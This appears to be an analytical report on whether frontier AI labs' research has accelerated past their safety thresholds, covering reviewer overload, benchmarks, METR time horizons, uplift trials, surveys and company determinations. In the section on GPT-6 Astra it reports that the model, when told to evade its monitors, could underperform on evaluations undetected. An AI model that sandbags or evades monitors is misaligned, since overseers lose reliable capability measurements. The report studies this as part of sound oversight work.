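Bodkin and colleagues challenge the idea of human control more directly. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece became too difficult for an expert. Reviewers would still approve the work, but their approval would become a weaker and weaker check on it.

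Two OpenAI researchers describe something like this. One, who posts as roon, wrote that people there now have little choice but to ask one model to read another's output, and that they were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. The other, Daniel Selsam, wrote that his fellow researchers are becoming less able and less willing to treat work done by models as truly their own. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by OpenAI's count, its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. At that rate, a researcher who did nothing but review would have to check three days of work each day.

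Bodkin and colleagues also looked for evidence in public code, since laboratories don't publish figures on how well their staff understand AI output. They studied changes to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the quarters up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about half to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects active throughout.

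Multiplying the increase in code by the fall in the comment rate gives roughly the same total number of comments as before, or slightly more. The calculation is rough because the two figures describe somewhat different groups of changes, but the result is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and spread it over nearly three times as much code.

Reviewers may also be leaving fewer comments because the code is better, or because automated reviewers now catch the simple mistakes that people used to point out. Among ordinary changes where the researchers found no sign of AI use, the share that received a human review stayed at around 80%, so review has not collapsed everywhere. Volunteers on public projects may also behave differently from a laboratory's paid staff. The study is better evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each line than that they now miss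 dangerous errors.

More time might not fully restore their understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If the same holds in AI research, people who delegate the work gradually lose some of the knowledge they need to judge it.

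*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues more generally that review becomes a formality when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can check, they are held responsible for errors, and outsiders can submit more with little effort. One of its examples is academic publishing, where an estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to a major 2026 machine-learning conference were entirely AI-generated. It suggests limiting incoming material to what reviewers can check. A laboratory could do this whenever it chose because it decides how many agents it runs, whereas a conference can't easily stop strangers from submitting papers.

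Doing so would slow it down. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as its models write it. A company in that position can wait for its reviewers, in which case human direction does limit the pace, or it can let them approve more than they understand. The first laboratory can combine careful approval with doubled progress only if checking is a small part of the work. Under competitive pressure, its managers would have a strong reason to reduce the checking.

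The same pressure exists in the laboratories that Anthropic's threshold misses. Their staff produce two to three times as much research as they would without AI, and people have to approve all of it, whether progress is a quarter faster or no faster. Missing these cases is therefore easier to defend if the concern is time than if it is control. A threshold set at a lower pace would still miss the third laboratory, where progress is no faster than normal but reviewers may still be overwhelmed. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage and Google's level for stealth and situational awareness could apply there, because neither depends on how fast AI is improving.

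## Can tests and surveys show how much a model speeds up research?

Tests and surveys can show that a model has become more useful to AI researchers, but they can't yet show precisely how much it speeds up research. In most tests, a model works alone on a set task. In a laboratory where people direct the research, the relevant measure is uplift, the difference the model makes to people's output. Researchers try to measure uplift directly with controlled trials and surveys. Trials have become hard to run because many software developers don't want to work without AI, and survey respondents tend to overestimate how much it helps them.

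### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI reports its current tests of AI self-improvement in the GPT-6 Astra system card, a document on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write kernels, the small programs that do the basic calculations on a chip, for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
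| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing model in five hours on one GPU | Share of the gap closed between the raw model and a finished version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems of the kind found on the competition site Kaggle | Percentile rank among strong AI-generated solutions |

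The debugging test is the closest to OpenAI's daily work. Experienced researchers originally took hours or days to fix these bugs. Astra solved 32 of the 41 (78.05%), which is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the score that OpenAI treats as an indication of its High level. OpenAI expects debugging to improve early, because it mostly requires searching through a lot of information, and thinks it could speed up research dramatically. But 41 bugs is a small set. If they were a random sample of the bugs OpenAI's researchers run into, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 88%.

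In the NanoGPT test, the model has to reach a target level of quality in as little training time as possible. OpenAI calculates the score as

(baseline time − new time) / baseline time,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The best human solution scores 72.38%. If the baseline took 60 minutes, that person's version would take about 16.6. A score of 80% would look only slightly better, but it would mean 12 minutes, more than a quarter less than the human record. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol here too. OpenAI warns that success with such a small model doesn't demonstrate that Astra could design and operate a frontier training run.

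PostTrainBench Lite covers the later stage of training, in which developers turn a raw model into a useful one. Astra gets one of three small open models and one of four benchmarks, and must choose the data and the training method itself. Suppose the raw model scores 20 on a maths benchmark and the reference version, trained to follow instructions, scores 60. If Astra raises the raw model to 50, it has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap and gets 0.75. Any result of 60 or above gets 1, so the test can't distinguish beating the reference version from matching it. An AI judge checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a zero if it finds any.

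MLE-Bench Revised is limited in a different way because it doesn't compare the model with people. OpenAI ranks the model's answers against reference solutions that it produces with an AI system using extra computation on each problem. A high rank shows that the model comes close to that system.

OpenAI introduced this suite with GPT-5.6 Sol. It retired an earlier test, Monorepo-Bench, because models were approaching the maximum score and their results no longer distinguished them. It dropped another, OPQA, after finding that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Both were good reasons, but replacing tests makes it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI defines its High level by comparison with 2024, and a new test can contribute to that comparison only if OpenAI also runs its older models on it.

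### Tests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic tests how well its models could substitute for its researchers, which corresponds to the first condition of its threshold. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report the company published in August 2026, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. On AECI, Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress.

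The commentary's guess is that Anthropic built Model 2 for a particular purpose, without a full set of general skills. If so, a general index would understate how much the model could help researchers. The substitution score of 62.8% doesn't mean that Model 2 could replace that share of the research staff, because the work that is hardest to test, such as choosing a research direction, is probably also the hardest to automate.

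Google gives its models extra tools and computation in its early-warning evaluations to test the kind of system people are likely to build with them. It says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its safety margin. In the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google also publishes figures on how its models perform in real research inside the company.

### Working alone and working with people

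A test of a model working alone leaves out everything that people contribute. According to the cybersecurity section of OpenAI's Astra system card, researchers who look for security holes with AI agents usually direct the agents, share ideas with them, point them to parts of the program the researchers know, and stop them from following dead ends. OpenAI forbade its experts to do any of this when they tested whether Astra could attack well-defended software, because it wanted to know what the model could do autonomously. That restriction makes sense for an attack that might run without skilled people, but in a laboratory where people direct the research, their guidance is part of what makes the model useful.

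The two measurements can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, a team has 41 bugs that would each take ten hours to fix by hand, or 410 hours in total. A model proposes a fix for every bug, and 32 of the fixes are right. A person spends an hour checking each fix, then fixes the other nine bugs by hand. The work now takes 41 + 90 = 131 hours, so debugging is about three times as fast. If debugging used to take up a fifth of the team's time and nothing else changes, the team overall works 1.16 times as fast.

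A second model can't fix any of the bugs alone, but it always narrows the search enough for a person to fix each one in half the usual time. It makes the team 1.11 times as fast. The first model scores 78% on the test and the second scores 0%, yet they speed up this team by almost the same amount.

A model's score, whether low or high, therefore doesn't show whether the model has a large effect on research under human direction. Scores are more useful for comparing successive models. If each new model solves more research bugs than the last, it's reasonable to think models are becoming more helpful, even if nobody can calculate from the scores how much faster research goes.

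### Time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model is likely to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

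p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a 3-hour horizon at 80% success.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work without help. Agents usually finish a task several times faster. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model can do any job that takes 12 hours. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and a way to check the result automatically. The people METR times are new to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day, so an employee who already knew the code might finish a "12-hour" task much sooner.

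Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

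The estimates also became less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few were left. It also had fewer measurements of how long people take to do long tasks, so it had to estimate more of those times. In May 2026, METR published a figure for an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

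METR's method of measuring horizons also affects how fast progress appears. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and a new system for running the tests. Its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes progress look about a quarter faster. Some of the difference may arise because the two estimates used slightly different sets of models.

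Two later analyses examined how reliable these estimates are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling doesn't necessarily mean that models improve by the same amount each time.

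On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers was still exponential.

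One would expect that pattern in a laboratory with human-directed acceleration, where people would supply the judgement and leave the checkable work to AI. A test of judgement would show that the models still needed people, but it would show little about how fast those people were now working.

Horizons on benchmarks are also much longer than horizons in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

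The comparison is a little unfair to METR, because Naam used horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from another capability index, and METR calls figures above 16 hours unreliable. But METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, so some gap is to be expected. A model with a short horizon in real work may still provide a large uplift. If people can divide a two-week project into one-hour pieces, a model with a one-hour horizon may help with most of it.

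### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial measures uplift most directly, because chance decides who uses AI on which task. In early 2025 METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most of them used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

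Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had cut their time by roughly a fifth, so their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since the tools were much weaker than today's and the developers knew their own projects unusually well. The developers' misjudgement is still relevant wherever a company relies on its staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work.

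METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and thinks the true figure is probably higher. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because doing them by hand would be painful.

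Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so all ten take 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps most, METR measures a saving of 10%.

Some developers had also started running several agents at once, or doing something else while an agent worked, and found it difficult to report how long a task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks for which METR had not allowed AI.

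METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials with better pay, or trials in which everybody gets the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it, which would prevent developers from choosing tasks to suit the trial. But even more developers might then refuse to join, and METR would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

These trials cover open-source programming, which resembles only part of AI research. A company could run a trial on its own researchers to measure how much AI speeds up their work, but it would have to take AI away from some of them for weeks. The greater the speedup, the more research progress the company would lose during the trial.

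### Estimating the gain from records of AI use

Collecting transcripts of people's work with AI is easier than running an experiment in which people have to work without it. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with the coding tool Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed a message. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

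METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the staff's real gain in productivity. People choose to use AI where they expect it to help, and the calculation omits the rest of their working day. Someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast, and another four in meetings, does 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in eight, or 2.5 times as much as without AI. The AI model also tended to estimate longer times than people did. When several staff members estimated their own savings over a few days, all of them gave lower figures than the transcript method.

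Another problem is that people take on different work when AI makes it faster. In a small sample that METR checked by hand, nearly half of the estimated hours were for work that the staff member wouldn't have done without AI. A useful tool that nobody would have built without AI has some value, but the hours saved overstate it.

The person with the largest time saving had more than two main agents running on average, while the others usually had little more than one. A trial in which people work on one task at a time would miss this kind of gain, which is the kind that matters most in a laboratory where each person directs many agents. METR couldn't tell whether the extra agents caused the saving, or whether the additional work was worth much.

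Counting lines of code is even less reliable. In the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, one participant described a team that could try out more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Another considered a case where coding initially takes half of researchers' time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, total output and the amount of code could at most double. A company whose code output rises much more than that is probably writing more code for each result.

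### Asking the staff

A developer can survey its own staff cheaply and without taking AI away from anyone. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to them or their team with AI). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the value question.

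Speed and value differ partly because AI changes which tasks people do. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important to the project, so speed rises much more than value. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, but it's harder for people to estimate.

Whether a company asks researchers about speed or value makes a considerable difference to its estimate of overall progress. In the invented laboratory, where half of progress is assumed to come from training compute, multiplying researchers' work by 1.4 makes total progress about 9% faster, while multiplying it by 3 makes it about 37% faster. A company that asked about speed and treated the answers as value could overestimate its acceleration fourfold.

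Even the value estimates may be too high, for several reasons. The median respondent put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial from that period had found a slowdown. The people and tasks were different, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

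The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, excluding its own staff and contacts, who were much more likely to reply. People who use AI most may have been the most interested in answering.

Anthropic's surveys have been smaller. Fewer than 20 people answered those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 130 answered a Slack poll for Mythos. A LessWrong post by wunan quotes criticism of the Opus 4.5 results. Heavy users in that survey reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3. When the mean is that much higher than the median, a few people have usually given very large answers, and with fewer than 20 respondents, one or two can be enough. METR's May 2026 review concluded that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the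 questions and their coarseness.

METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they are more used to judging what AI spending achieves. They might still be wrong, but they wouldn't be judging their own work. Repeating the same questions over time would also help, since a constant error distorts the trend less than it distorts any single estimate. METR's respondents expected a value gain of 2.5 times by March 2027, and a later survey could compare that forecast with the gain they report then.

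### A company's own record

Google is willing to use the speedup in its own research as evidence, alongside its tests, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine learning research. If Google's researchers have tried to get the most out of a model and their work has barely sped up, outsiders probably can't get much more out of it.

Looking at the record also addresses a weakness of solo tests. Google's researchers can give a model as much guidance, computing power and time as they like, whereas PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours and one chip. But another company might get more from a similar model with the same effort, for example by organising its agents better or having fewer people who must approve each experiment. METR measured more acceleration at Anthropic than across all developers. Unless the benchmarks explain the whole gap, one company's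 record can understate how much a similar model would speed up research at another.

METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates what such a record contains. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic provided data on each stage of training, the computing power it used, the scores of unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also looked at staff numbers and AI usage, which help separate the effect of AI from that of hiring. Even with this access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

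AECI estimates also vary a lot when they depend on a few recent models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, which implied that progress had become 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast. The post roughly estimates from the graph that the score rose by 8 points in two months, a gain that used to take about six. That would be a threefold acceleration, but it is based on a single jump between two models.

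METR's estimate of a doubling also applies only to well-specified tasks, which benchmarks cover best. If judgement improves more slowly, as METR's November tests suggest it might, AI's overall capabilities may not have accelerated as much as the index.

Outsiders using only published models would also have measured a smaller change. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Without those models, one could argue that Mythos was a single large step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

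## What have developers concluded about their own models?

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI concluded, a week apart, that they had reached their AI research thresholds. People were still directing the research at both companies. Until then both had judged their released models to be below these thresholds, though Anthropic had become less and less sure.

| Date | Developer | What it assessed | Conclusion |
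|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below AI R&D-4 (replacing an entry-level researcher) |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below AI R&D-4 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Below High |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Future models and the overall rate of progress | Threshold met |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | High |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High |

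### Anthropic hedges its answer on Opus

In early 2026 Anthropic still had its entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case about the model's misalignment risks. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had said the same about Opus 4.5.

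A junior researcher's job includes work that is hard to test, such as taking over a colleague's half-finished project or noticing after three weeks that an approach isn't working. Once a model does well on the tasks that can be tested, the developer has to ask people who work with the model whether it could do the rest of the job.

Anthropic did not rely on that judgement alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as the determination. A wrong determination would do less harm because the company had already done much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

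As a hedge, though, a sabotage report covers only one of the two dangers, the chance that a model works against its developer. It doesn't protect against the company misjudging how fast its research is going, which came under a separate threshold at the time.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. This raised the threshold just as the company was finding it hard to say that its models were below the old one, which may look suspicious. Anthropic's explanation, that the main danger at the old threshold was sabotage, is consistent with what it had done for Opus. But the change also meant that Anthropic no longer had to decide whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, a decision it had described as increasingly difficult.

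### Anthropic declares the threshold met

After the rewrite, the pace of progress mattered much more. By Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling would take, the fourfold productivity gain that its staff reported with Mythos Preview was far from enough to reach the threshold. By Redwood Research's guess, staff needed to be only a quarter more productive than they already said they were. The survey could therefore support the conclusion that the threshold had not been reached, but how close it was depended on how much productivity gains speed up progress, which nobody had measured.

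By the autumn it was hard to deny confidently that models had crossed the threshold. On 5 November METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and its view that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz thought the acceleration had "obviously" been happening, and noted that it was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

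Five days after METR published, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. Because this determination was forward-looking, it doesn't settle whether METR was right about July. If METR was right, Anthropic was above the threshold for nearly four months before declaring it. But the measurements are so rough that a company waiting for the lower end of METR's uncertainty interval to reach 2 might wait a long time while its models kept improving.

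In November, Anthropic declared that it had crossed its AI research capability threshold because of the pace of research progress, although people were still in charge of the research. Under a threshold based on autonomy, it would have had little reason to declare a crossing then.

### GPT-6 Astra and the debugging test

OpenAI relied on tests for its September conclusion. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, places Astra's score on the research debugging test below the company's "indicative threshold" for the High level. A model that still fails on many research bugs is probably not yet doing the rest of a good engineer's job either.

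The argument is reasonable, but the margin may have been small. Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs, or 78%, and one more would have taken it above 80%. A good mid-career engineer might not have done better on 41 experiments that other people had built. OpenAI says it set several of the marks for its new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary. It gives no such explanation in its discussion of the debugging test, so outsiders can't tell why it set the mark at 80%.

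A low score is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model could have underperformed on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these conditions were adversarial, and the result is not evidence that Astra held back on the debugging test. But a developer that uses a test to rule out a capability is relying on the model to do its best. As models get better at hiding deliberate underperformance, low scores become less reliable than high ones.

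### What OpenAI reported three days later

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, describes how much the company's own researchers use AI agents.

By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

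OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal, set in autumn 2025, of having an "automated research intern" by September. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The agents wrote a lot of research code, and between January and August they increasingly provided technical help and monitored training runs. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported that fewer people came, and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

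People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The agents also needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The post does not compare any of this with the High level, which is described as the equivalent of giving every researcher an engineer. The comparison matters because OpenAI had placed Astra below that level three days earlier.

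### Had OpenAI already reached High?

The case that the High threshold had been reached is fairly simple. OpenAI defines High in terms of help, and the post describes a great deal of help. An assistant that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days, under direction, does much of what a research engineer does. "Intern" suggests somebody more junior, but few interns could ever finish a task that takes a skilled researcher several days. The interventions don't count much against the agents either, since a human engineer would probably ask a question or two during a six-hour task.

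The other reading is that 3.1 agent-workdays are not equivalent to 3.1 days of human output. Kahn described the figure as "more than three days of research output", but OpenAI was counting how long the agents ran. A workday is eight hours, so 3.1 workdays are about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work, on average. An agent that watches a training run overnight may add more than a full workday to the count, even though the researcher would otherwise have set an alarm and slept rather than stay up to watch it.

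OpenAI has good reasons to be cautious about its own numbers. It warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these numbers, because the work that AI does worst becomes the bottleneck. It also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have raised the number of experiments even without agents. If a day of an agent's work were worth a day of a person's, OpenAI's effective research workforce would have grown from less than twice its human staff to about four times in a single summer, but nothing in the post suggests a change that large.

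But agents don't have to be worth that much for OpenAI to reach High. With 3.1 agent-workdays for each human one, the average researcher gains the equivalent of a full-time engineer if an agent's day is worth about 32% of an engineer's (1 / 3.1). If researchers spend a quarter of their time supervising agents, and that time is worth as much as an engineer's, the figure rises to about 40% (1.25 / 3.1). Agents that usually finish a task several times faster than people might well reach that figure, even after allowing for failures and work nobody really needed.

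Under the invented laboratory's assumptions, agents worth 32% of an engineer would make total progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Even if an agent's day of work were worth as much as a person's, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI could therefore have been well past its High level and still far from the fivefold speed-up in its Critical level.

The word "every" is a bigger obstacle. A user at the 90th percentile was spending almost twelve times as much on agents as the median researcher. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which would pay for an engineer at many companies, although a tool's cost is a poor guide to how much it helps. Some of the light users may not matter here, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and some of them might have little use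 for a research engineer. OpenAI probably hadn't reached High if the threshold requires each researcher to get an engineer's worth of help, but it may well have if the average is what matters.

There is also some doubt about which model would have reached the threshold. OpenAI had restricted internal use of Astra that summer, first until it made the model widely available to staff, and again from 7 August because of the model's cyber capabilities. Earlier models therefore probably did much of the work behind the mid-August figure. OpenAI had released those models without rating any of them High. If a model did reach the threshold without OpenAI recognising it, that may have happened before Astra.

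On balance, the figures suggest that the average OpenAI researcher was getting help on about the scale that High describes, but running time is too loose a measure of work to prove it. OpenAI's choice of evidence is the weaker part of its case, because it judged how much a model helps people mainly by testing what the model does alone. A better check would have been to estimate how long each of a sample of finished research projects would have taken the same team in 2024. Those estimates would also be subjective, but they would address the definition directly.

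### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

Almost eleven weeks after the first Astra card, OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about that model's successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, lists the evaluations used to assess the High level separately from those included for information. According to the determination quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Mowshowitz had expected this result and credited OpenAI with "admitting this rather than dodging".

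OpenAI rated the two models differently, although it released them on the same day and its researchers presumably had access to both. The change in the researchers' work since 2024 can't easily be divided between the two models, so OpenAI must have been judging what each is capable of. This suggests that "impact" in its definition means help a model could give rather than help already given. If so, the records of agent use are only indirect evidence for the threshold. A company could have these records and still reasonably say that no single model had reached High. The combined help from several models would then fall outside the definition, even if the researchers had all the assistance it describes.

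OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" to reach the level, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached it earlier. OpenAI has said that it began training a new model on 28 August, six days before it published the first Astra card, and that the new model was already outperforming all earlier models on the company's benchmarks. Internal models matter particularly for AI research because a model can speed up research before anybody outside the company knows it exists, whereas a model that could help make a biological weapon is most dangerous once outsiders can use it.

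The day after the determination, OpenAI followed up its September figures with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which sorts the measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include agent use, its cost relative to human labour and how researchers spend their time. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 3.1 agent-workdays in the September post are therefore an input, and a company would need output measures to show that its research had produced more. Two of the three output measures are doubtful, since a laboratory can write more code and run more experiments without learning more. The capabilities index comes closest to what an outsider would want to know, though it can't separate the effect of AI from that of extra chips.

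OpenAI's conclusion, like Anthropic's, is about a model that assists people. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in that role. In September, OpenAI's staff were still choosing the research and deciding what to scale up, and an automated researcher was a goal for 2028. A test of whether OpenAI's research ran without human direction would probably have given the same result in November as in September, and so missed the change that OpenAI reported.

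### What Google's internal figures can show

Google's internal figures, from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, fall short of the forecasts based on METR's trend and even further short of *AI 2027*. Naam found that, at 80% success, the task lengths in that scenario were 114 times as long as Google's figure and 111 times as long as OpenAI's.

These figures are mainly relevant to Google's higher level, which concerns replacing whole teams. A team's projects last for months and include long stretches of work that nobody has defined in advance. If Gemini succeeds reliably only on much shorter tasks, it is probably some way from replacing a team, unless it can break a project up and manage the pieces by itself.

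The figures are of little use for judging Google's lower level, which depends on whether people have used a model to accelerate progress substantially. Agents can be useful even when their tasks are short, as they were at OpenAI. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Over part of the same period, its researchers more than tripled their use of agents relative to human labour, and in November OpenAI declared that a model had reached High. To judge its lower level, Google would need to compare its present rate of progress with its past rate and decide what counts as "substantially".

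### Outside checks

Every determination in the table is a company's judgement of its own models. Anthropic's record shows why a second opinion is useful. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy that specified them. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which was probably right because models were then so far from the thresholds. If a model were close to a threshold, leaving out those techniques could lead a developer to conclude wrongly that the model had not reached it.

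Anthropic has since accepted more scrutiny on this threshold than OpenAI or Google. METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports in May and November 2026 and spent eleven weeks on a separate study of the company's rate of progress. In April Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The trust may now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer, and receives regular briefings. Employees who suspect the company is breaking the policy have more ways to report it and can enquire informally first.

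The reviewers cannot overrule Anthropic, and METR's view that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold in July had no automatic effect. Because of Anthropic's redactions, other outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the evidence. The review was still worth having because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a question where the company had an obvious interest in the answer, and Anthropic's own determination followed within days.

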